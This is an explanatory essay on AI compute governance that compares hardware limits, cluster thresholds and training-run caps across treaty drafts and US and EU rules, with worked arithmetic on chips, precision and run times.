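# Combining limits on AI hardware with caps on individual training runs

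## Two things a compute limit can measure

Compute limits restrict the computing power that goes into artificial intelligence (AI). Some limit hardware, such as how many specialised AI chips a state or company may hold, or how many it may connect at one site. Others limit use, meaning how much calculation a developer may use to make any single AI model. The EU's AI Act, for example, already attaches duties to this quantity. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission and test the model. Several groups would go further and forbid the largest models by international agreement, because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Their drafts tend to restrict both hardware and use.

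### Training runs, inference and two units

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a developer arranges in a fixed structure. During training, a computer passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from what the data show, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. A training run is one such process from start to finish. A treaty needs a wider definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, uses one that includes any computation that optimises a model's parameters.

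The first stage, pre-training, uses a large and varied body of data to give the model its general knowledge. Developers then adapt the model in post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by rewarding good answers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much computation as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. They therefore advised regulators to count only pre-training. Those numbers predate the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 on, which rely much more on post-training, so they are a poor guide to training runs today.

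Inference is the use of a finished model to calculate a reply to a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3 × 10^23 operations, a trillion times the 3 × 10^11 needed for a single inference. But a popular model answers so many prompts that its lifetime inference can use several orders of magnitude more computation than its training did. The same chips can do both training and inference, which complicates every limit on hardware.

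People in the field use "compute" to mean both the machines and the amount of calculation, which are measured in different units. FLOP (floating-point operations) is a count of arithmetic steps and measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s is the number of those steps per second and measures the computing power of hardware. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has covered and FLOP/s to its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip that performs 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit precision (a format that stores each number in 16 binary digits). In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

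The A100's successor, the H100, reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15, and has become the usual unit of comparison. One H100-equivalent is that much computing speed from any mix of AI chips, so an inspector can express the total computing speed of a warehouse of different chips as one number. The number leaves out memory, which also matters in training, although Scher and colleagues judge it less important than speed.

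### Why large runs need clusters

A single H100 at full speed would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report a run. Ten thousand H100s would need a little under four months at full speed, or nearly eight at half speed, which is the utilisation Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates.

The chips also have to work as one machine. Each takes a share of the data or a slice of the model, and in conventional training they exchange gradients at every step, the numbers that show which way to shift each parameter. Inference puts much less load on the network between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a group serving a text model has to send out only tokens, the fragments of text that make up a reply,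 while a group taking part in a larger training run must send out gradients, which are far bulkier.

A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough to share one task. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if their servers can exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they perform workloads together. The last condition matters because the first two would miss low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips work alone for many steps and rarely exchange updates. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to let several modest data centres, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out a large run together.

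### Computation as a stand-in for capability

Regulators care about what a model can do, but they have no good way to measure that in advance, so they count operations. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how a model's loss (its error on the training material or on held-out tests) falls as training computation increases, with data and parameters increasing to match. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or pursues the wrong goal, and people will also rely on it more heavily.

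Each of these links is loose, as Heim and Koessler stress. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly while loss fell smoothly. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well a society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler defend the measure as practical because a developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it and can't easily cut the total without weakening the model, at least while the algorithms stay the same. But algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

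Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a FLOP threshold should work as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing, and that those tests should generally determine the choice of safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says more bluntly that compute thresholds should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A run cap, which limits the total FLOP used in one training run, sets such a condition. Scher and colleagues concede that they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they use computation as "an available proxy" because nobody can reliably predict those capabilities beforehand.

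The disagreement is about whether testing can come in time. If a regulator can examine a finished model and order fixes, a ban based on FLOP alone is needlessly crude. If finishing the model could itself be the disaster, the examination comes too late, and a rough number fixed in advance is about the best limit available. Because the number is rough, a cap forbids harmless large runs and permits dangerous small ones. The treaty draft addresses the first problem by exempting uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and the second by restricting research into better algorithms.

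Inference also weakens the proxy. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model whose training stayed below a threshold may match models above it if its operator uses more computation on each answer. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, used. But someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times its normal inference budget might be unable to use most of it, because getting past each plateau takes substantial research. One possible fix is to set two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for models in general and something like 10^24 for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. A cap on training runs does not restrict computation after training ends, but a limit on hardware does, because operators need chips both to train models and to run them. This is among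 the better reasons to combine the two.

### Stock, rate and total

A hardware ceiling, one of three kinds of compute limit, restricts the stock of AI chips that a party may hold, produce or install, wherever the chips are and whether or not they are connected. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues includes an optional rule of this kind. It would let the governing council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips so that no country could accumulate enough to leave the agreement and quickly train a forbidden model.

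A cluster threshold restricts a rate. It is the amount of connected hardware above which a site must be declared, monitored or licensed, and lawmakers can write it in FLOP/s or in H100-equivalents. The same draft puts it at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. Suppose one company keeps 16,000 H100s in a single hall, and another keeps the same number in a thousand unconnected rooms of 16 each. Their stocks are equal, but only the hall crosses the threshold. (The draft forbids splitting up chips to get under the line, which shows that its drafters foresaw the trick.)

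A cap on a training run limits the total computation it uses, measured in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of them name such a cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A total is a rate multiplied by time, so a small cluster that runs for long enough can reach any cap. The limit on the rate and the cap on the total therefore have to be chosen to fit each other.

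### What an inspector can find out

A stock of chips is the easiest of these quantities to check, because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The count is still incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres covered the location of only 15% of them.

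Satellite images can help find large sites. Above about 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container with nothing distinctive outside. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on one open analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites and a determined state may be able to hide larger ones.

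Even a complete count of chips would not show how they are used. Heim and Koessler observe that a cluster threshold applies to the possession of hardware, which its owner can use either to train models or to serve them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors could measure energy use and traffic but could not verify what the chips are computing. A limit on the size of each cluster also does not limit the total computation done across several clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how a developer could split a training run into sub-tasks that each fit within the permitted cluster size but together exceed the FLOP threshold. Inspections of one site at a time would not detect this violation.

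A run cap limits the dangerous activity itself, so enforcing it requires the most knowledge. Someone has to establish what the chips did and add it up across sites and months. Scher and Thiergart propose a way to do this. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, and a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart consider the task difficult, largely because rival states would have to build the facility that houses the trusted machines and because cheats will disguise one kind of work as another.

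Heim and Koessler are more hopeful, and say that cloud companies can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design. The two positions are compatible, because a cloud company checking its customer has every reason to report honestly, whereas Scher and Thiergart are considering a government that owns the data centre and wants to cheat. In both cases, the calculation covers only recorded chips. A run cap therefore can't constrain anyone without a hardware count, though a hardware count can work without a run cap.

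### Does joining the limits close gaps, or only add rules?

That dependence is a reason to pair the two limits and also a reason to doubt that pairing them helps much. A census of chips could provide the list needed to apply a rule about their use, and the rule could provide the information about use that the census lacks. But if both rely on the same register, inspectors and chip security features, one failure could defeat both, and the second rule would add paperwork but little protection.

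Koopmanschap and Barten sort violations by the route a violator takes. A developer can misuse chips that the authorities already monitor, divert newly made chips before they reach a monitored site, or use existing chips that the authorities never found. Layers of enforcement guard the same route when a violator has to get past all of them. For example, a developer in a monitored data centre might have to deceive both the official who approves runs in advance and the inspector who re-runs a sample of the work. Layers guard different routes when getting past any one of them is enough. Strict checks on monitored chips, for instance, don't stop a smuggler from filling a hidden site with other chips.

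## How a hardware limit and a run cap constrain each other

A developer who owns some chips and wants to train a model meets both limits in one short calculation. The size of a run depends on how many chips take part, how fast they are, how much of that speed they achieve and how long the developer is willing to wait:

C = N × r × u × T

A training run's total computation in FLOP is C = N × r × u × T, where N is the number of chips, r is the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s, u is utilisation (the share of that peak the chips reach), and T is the duration in seconds. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, with different letters, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so that developers can work out whether the AI Act's thresholds apply to them.

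A hardware ceiling or a cluster threshold limits N × r, and a run cap limits C. Neither limits u or T, so a developer can make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer, or finish a permitted run sooner by adding chips.

Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Language-model training commonly reaches 20% to 60% of the peak, and the Commission's examples assume 50%. Developers can also estimate C from the model's design, without knowing anything about the chips. For the usual kind of large language model, C is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is within 30% of the true value.

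### Why precision changes the answer

Halving the bits a chip uses for each number roughly doubles the rate at which it performs operations. An H100, for example, goes from about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit precision to 1.98 × 10^15 in 8-bit. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit precision can therefore perform the same number of operations in about half the time.

In one worked example, the Commission estimates the compute used to train a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. Using the 16-bit rate and 50% utilisation, it arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips had worked in 8-bit precision, the same hours would come to 1.3 × 10^24. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, so an authority could approve the 16-bit run but not the 8-bit one. An inspector who has only a log of chip-hours can't tell which precision the chips used,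 and so can't tell whether the run was forbidden.

Regulators also have to decide whether an operation on short numbers counts as much as one on long numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The two rules give the same count for 8-bit work, because the number of operations performed is higher than the 16-bit equivalent. If their draft counted only 16-bit equivalents, a developer could switch from 16-bit to 8-bit precision and do twice as much arithmetic under the same cap.

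The draft measures hardware by its 16-bit speed, or by speed multiplied by bit length, which stays the same when halving the bits doubles the speed. So a cluster's size in H100-equivalents doesn't depend on the precision its owner chooses, but the time it takes to reach the run cap does.

### Sixteen chips and a two-year wait

Scher and colleagues use this arithmetic to justify their cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. They assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which they describe as "realistic but optimistic". The cluster then performs 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the draft requires advance approval, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

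The cluster threshold makes the run cap slow to break. Anyone may keep up to 16 chips outside a declared facility (a data centre whose chips are registered with the verifying authority and open to it). The owner could in principle use them to train a model that exceeds the cap, but only by keeping every chip on that one job for two years. Developers usually finish even their largest runs within a few months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a 730-day run would be "unprecedentedly long" and might be detected.

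That "might" is important because MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. The two years also apply only to 16 chips working alone. Ten such clusters pooling their work with no loss of speed would need about ten weeks.

The time a run takes on undeclared chips gives much less protection at the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that people with undeclared chips could feasibly complete a run of that size, and a single cluster of 16 chips could complete about 50 a year. Whether developers seek approval for runs just above the threshold therefore depends on their honesty and on the chance that someone reports them. Scher and colleagues tolerate this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless, but they say an authority would have to keep watching in case better algorithms change that.

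Drafters can also choose the wait first and use the formula to find the cluster threshold. If they want a forbidden run to take two years, the threshold has to be 16 chips for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 160 for 10^25 and 1,600 for 10^26. A treaty that combined a 16-chip threshold with a cap of 10^26 would impose a wait of 200 years, far more than it needs, and would put many small owners under inspection for little gain. A 1,600-chip threshold with a cap of 10^24 would leave a wait of only one week.

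### How firm the two years are

The table shows how long 16 H100s would take under other assumptions.

| Precision | Utilisation | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 24 days | 6.7 years |
| 16-bit | 50% | 15 days | 4.0 years |
| 8-bit | 30% | 12 days | 3.3 years |
| 8-bit | 50% | 7.3 days | 2.0 years |
| 8-bit | 70% | 5.2 days | 1.4 years |

With the same number of chips, the longest wait is nearly five times the shortest. Scher and colleagues chose values near the fast end, which is prudent for a limit that someone may try to beat. But developers are already moving to even shorter number formats. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can calculate in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that its arithmetic is two to three times as fast as 8-bit. On chips with the same 16-bit rating, a run entirely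 in 4-bit precision would reach 10^24 FLOP in 8 to 12 months.

Nobody seems able yet to train a good large model with every layer in 4-bit precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several recipes on models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. When they put every layer of the smaller model into 4-bit precision, training became unstable after about 300 billion tokens, even with their best recipe. When they kept the last 15% of the layers in 16-bit precision, both models trained on a trillion tokens and finished with a training loss about 1% worse than in full 16-bit training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger model that was also trained mostly in 4-bit precision, with the final 16 of its 108 layers and several other components kept in higher precision.

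Those slower layers use up much of the gain. If 15% of the operations run at the 16-bit rate and the rest in 4-bit precision, 16 H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly 14 to 17 months. At 70% utilisation, the 14-month figure falls to about ten. To bring that back up to two years, the drafters would have to lower the cluster threshold from 16 chips to about 7. In their commentary, they mention 8 as a value they might need to adopt.

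How long a developer will let a training run continue is harder to estimate than how fast its chips are. With the original assumptions, 16 chips perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in three months, 5 × 10^23 in a year and 2.5 × 10^24 in five years. A company that has to sell its model before competitors overtake it will rarely wait two years, but a government with a secret project might. The useful life of the chips sets some limit, which Scher and colleagues put at only a few years.

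### A million chips and 17 minutes

A country that uses AI widely needs far more than 16 chips, mainly to answer users' prompts. If a treaty let each party hold one million H100-equivalents, all in declared facilities, that stock would perform about 10^21 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 minutes and 10^26 in about 28 hours.

Chips and time are interchangeable in the formula only while utilisation holds up, and utilisation drops when too many chips share a small job. A developer with a million chips would therefore not spread a run of 10^24 FLOP over all of them. The developer would more likely divide them into a thousand groups of a thousand, each of which could finish a run of that size in about 12 days. A hardware ceiling alone would have to be about 390 chips to make such a run take even one month, and a ceiling that low would rule out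 wide use of existing models. A ceiling high enough for inference on a national scale therefore does not bound a training run, so the run cap has to bound it.

The run cap has the opposite weakness, because it limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. A million chips perform about 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is mainly meant to stop their owner from putting all of that into one model, but the owner can still use it for some 31,000 separate runs just under the limit. The Commission's way of counting also leaves out most research, since developers need not include exploratory projects or failed experiments with synthetic data (training material that a model has generated).

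Many small runs are a concern because researchers use them to find better algorithms, which let a run of permitted size produce a more capable model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power this research takes. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. By these estimates, about half of the innovations could have been developed under a limit on total operations as low as the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half could also have been developed under a limit of eight H100s, which is half of what the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside declared facilities.

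These figures come from published experiments, so they omit failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale, but researchers working under a limit would probably learn to get the same results with less computation. The estimate is rough, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP on each run would do little to slow this kind of work unless the estimate is wrong by a wide margin. Barnett also found that the computation behind new innovations was growing about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 (excluding those that need almost no computation) will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Sixteen chips would then need two years to complete one such project, while a million could complete tens of thousands a year.

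Barnett discusses a different rule, which would limit experimentation directly by setting a budget for all the operations one actor may use in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. A single H100 would use that up in 12 days, so a budget of this size could apply to an individual researcher but not to a country that also has to serve models to its population. A national budget would have to be many orders of magnitude larger or apply only to research, and a research-only budget would require an authority to tell research apart from inference on the same chips.

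Even a strict budget would miss some of the work, because nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total. They were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and a few passes through a model were enough to test them. But they needed a lot of hardware at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's memory among many chips, ran on machines with a combined speed of about 50 H100s. Neither a run cap nor a budget would have stopped that project, but a cluster threshold of 16 chips would have forced it into a declared facility.

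## Proposals and laws that have paired the two

Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared pair a cap on training runs with a numerical threshold for hardware or speed, and a fourth pairs one with limits on chip production. The sizes at which the proposals ban training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand, partly because their authors expect danger at different scales and partly because they want the limits to serve different purposes. The United States has come closest of any government to combining the two approaches. It wrote both kinds of threshold into two sets of rules, then withdrew both sets in 2025.

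### A low ban and a small site

Scher and colleagues want to prevent, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system, so as a precaution they would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers have already completed larger runs without disaster. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

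The 16-chip threshold supports that ban by moving larger groups of chips into sites where inspectors can see how the chips are used. People could keep using existing models, but MIRI's proposal also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which limits how much anyone can improve them.

The chip threshold does much less to enforce that second ban, the limit on post-training. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10^23. The parameters of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are public, so someone with 16 undeclared chips could start from a model above the 10^24 line and exceed the post-training limit in just over 73 days. The draft therefore does more to prevent new large models than to prevent upgrades to those already released.

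### Licences below a ban

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and his co-authors, is a plan to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. It combines bans at high compute thresholds with licences at lower ones. Koopmanschap and Barten list the ban thresholds as 10^27 FLOP for a training run and 10^19 FLOP/s for processing speed (about 10,000 H100s).

ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, explains the licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief for the United States. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, it would have to present plans for managing the model's risks, including a way to shut the model down. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they operated more than 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. They would have to track their hardware and check who their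 customers were, so that nobody could use large amounts of computing power for unregulated AI development. ControlAI has also published a version of the scheme for any country.

Licensing data centres as well as training runs gives the owner of the chips a reason to check on developers who rent them. A developer without a training licence would still have to find a data centre willing to risk its own licence, or build one in secret. The two checks are not fully independent, because one regulator would issue both licences, and a captured or understaffed regulator would weaken both.

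Besides setting numerical limits, ControlAI's proposal would let the regulator forbid particular abilities, such as an AI system improving other AI systems, in models of any size. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, and ControlAI wants it to catch modifications that make the model more capable.

### A speed limit for running models

Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also chose a training cap of 10^27 FLOP. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he pairs it with a hard limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, about the speed of 100,000 H100s. This second limit applies to "the compute rate of AI model outputs", or how fast a trained model may run, rather than to the size of a cluster.

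*Keep the Future Human* defines the rate in its *Appendixes* as the computation that goes into a system's next output divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on, so the two are easy to confuse. But a company with a million H100s could serve many separate systems without breaking the rule, provided that no one system of connected models used more than about a tenth of the chips. Aguirre's speed limit doesn't slow training, so the company could also train on all million chips, which at full speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days.

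Aguirre wants to limit running speed because heavy inference can make a model more capable after its training ends. The other proposals restrict inference only indirectly, through their rules on hardware. His 10^27 limit also covers more than an ordinary cap on training runs, because it applies to all the computation behind an output, including the training.

Aguirre's rule for clusters applies at a much lower level. A group of chips with fast connections that could perform more than 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue operating. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. He intends these reports to provide the figures that the caps depend on.

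In a footnote on the reporting level, Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. In 16-bit precision a B200 is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so he seems to have rated the B200 in a shorter number format. A regulator who counted both chips in 16-bit precision would set the reporting level at about 400 B200s. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by defining its unit with a fixed precision.

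### Production and total holdings

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" with three parts. Chips would have built-in limits on the work they can do, registers would track them from factory to user, and governments would restrict exports and set production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the parts to the legs of a tripod, which is "liable to collapse" if one is removed. On this account, no part can serve as a backup if another fails.

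Koopmanschap and Barten describe the proposal's run cap as a ban at 10^25 FLOP. The original proposal only gives 10^25 FLOP, along with a cluster capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, as examples of figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and says that crossing them leads to closer scrutiny. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the later reading probably reflects what the group intended. Under either reading, they expect the number to change, and suggest that a panel of experts lower it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before.

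A production quota limits how fast the world's stock of chips can grow, but it doesn't reduce the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist or determine who may own them. Of the eight proposals, only this one and the draft by Scher and colleagues include a quota, and in the draft it is optional. Seven include a register of where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables have no entry for a ceiling on the total that a state or company may hold.

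There are good reasons for the gap. A ceiling on total holdings would fix each country's share of the AI industry, including the part that only answers users' questions, so governments would have to agree on those shares before anything else. As the example of a million chips showed, a ceiling would also do little by itself to stop a forbidden run. It would, however, limit how much a state could do in the first months after it left an agreement and expelled the inspectors. A production quota offers some of the same protection, but more slowly.

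Other proposals pair the two kinds of rule without setting a rate. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines regulation of large training runs with an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a proposal called Plan A, under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Any data centre that trained AI would also publish basic facts about its work, such as the size of its runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold and audits.

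### Dividing one number by the other

The last column of the table shows how long hardware at each rate limit, running at its full rated speed, would take to reach the matching limit on a training run. The table includes US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report large training runs and large clusters.

| Proposal or law | Rule | Run (FLOP) | Rate (FLOP/s) | What the rate measures | Run ÷ rate |
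|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) | Chips at an undeclared site | 2 years |
| MIRI | Ban on post-training | 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^16 | Chips at an undeclared site | 73 days |
| Scher and colleagues | Advance approval | 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^16 | Chips at an undeclared site | 7.3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban | 10^27 | 10^19 | Processing speed | 3.2 years |
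| ControlAI | Licence | 10^25 | 10^17 | Speed of a data centre or cloud provider | 3.2 years |
| Keep the Future Human | Ban | 10^27 | 10^20 | Speed at which a model runs | 116 days |
| Keep the Future Human | Reporting | 10^25 | 10^18 | Speed at which a model runs | 116 days |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Ban | 10^25 | None (production quotas) | – | – |
| Executive Order 14110 | Reporting | 10^26 | 10^20 | One connected cluster | 12 days |

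The first row agrees with the two years that Scher and colleagues calculate, because the effects of 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation cancel out. They would also cancel out in the other rows if those limits were meant as 16-bit speeds.

In Aguirre's proposal, the rate applies to running a finished model, so 116 days is not a minimum training time. He presents the two reporting thresholds as loosely equivalent, because a cluster that can run a model at the reporting rate could also train one of the reporting size in "several months".

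A more useful comparison is how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach each ban. Under *A Narrow Path*, a site just too small for a compute licence would need more than 300 years to reach the ban at 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster just too small to need the governor's permission would need about 32 years. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the figure is two years, so by this measure its hardware limit gives the weakest support to its training ban, even though its numbers are the strictest.

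But a violator can split a training run across several sites. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in three months takes about 127,000 H100s at full speed. If they lost no speed by working apart, they could be spread over about 1,270 unlicensed sites under *A Narrow Path*, or 127 clusters under Aguirre's plan. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only 127 chips at eight sites. A high cap is therefore much harder to break in secret than a low one, and it leaves inspectors with fewer places to search, but it permits training runs a thousand times larger. Scher and colleagues accept the harder enforcement of a low cap because they think the larger models may be the ones that kill people. A determined state might still be able to break the high cap, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for.

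### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report information but did not ban any models or hardware. Under section 4.2, companies had to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft and report the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre, connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

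A cluster at the order's reporting threshold could have completed a reportable run in about 12 days at full speed, or just over three weeks at half speed. Companies were normally willing to wait months, so they could complete a reportable run on a smaller cluster that they did not have to report. To cover every cluster able to finish such a run within three months at 50% utilisation in 16-bit precision, the order would have needed a threshold of about 26,000 H100s instead of 100,000.

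The gap mattered less than it would have in a treaty, since developers had to report the run itself and the government was dealing with a few well-known American companies. Still, the cluster reports could not have been an independent check on the run reports, because a company could conceal a run without owning a cluster that had to be reported.

The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, using the same two computing thresholds. It never came into force. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

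California's legislature approved a similar pairing, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have required operators of clusters of the size named in the federal order to identify customers who bought enough computation to train such a model, and to be able to cut those customers off.

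### The AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, came closer to a ceiling on holdings than any of the proposals above. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners faced no limit on advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could have practically none. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. That measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,824, so the allocation came to about 50,000 H100s per country.

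Companies could obtain more chips by getting their data centres authorised. Authorised operators had to meet security standards and report on their chips. The largest international operators also had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and its partner countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

The rule also placed export controls on the unpublished parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, with more crossing it each year than the year before. The control covered hardly any models when the department wrote it, but on that forecast it would have covered dozens within the decade.

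The rule's two numbers were both meant to keep the most advanced AI in friendly countries, but neither enforced the other. A country that gathered all its allocated chips in one place could have performed 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation. The rule would have controlled the export of a large American model to that country but would not have stopped it from training its own. It also placed no limit on the size of training runs in the United States. The rule shows that a government could express a ceiling on national holdings in a unit that covers different types of chip, and that it had a licensing office ready to apply the ceiling.

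No one knows whether the ceilings would have held, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Chip makers and several countries with allocations had objected to the rule.

### Where governments stand in October 2026

No government appears to be proposing a cap on training runs or a ceiling on its own hardware. The EU imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but does not forbid such training runs, and it has no matching rule for clusters. Governments that impose export controls restrict the stock of chips in other countries but not in their own.

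American policy has moved away from counting training operations. On 2 June 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. Developers may then ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies for oversight. Within weeks, officials had used the arrangement to influence the terms on which companies released two of the most powerful models. The administration reportedly settled the details in early August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the system is voluntary only in name.

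This approach applies only after a model exists, so it comes too late to address fears about the training itself. It also gives the government no reason to learn how many chips a company has or how long a run lasted.

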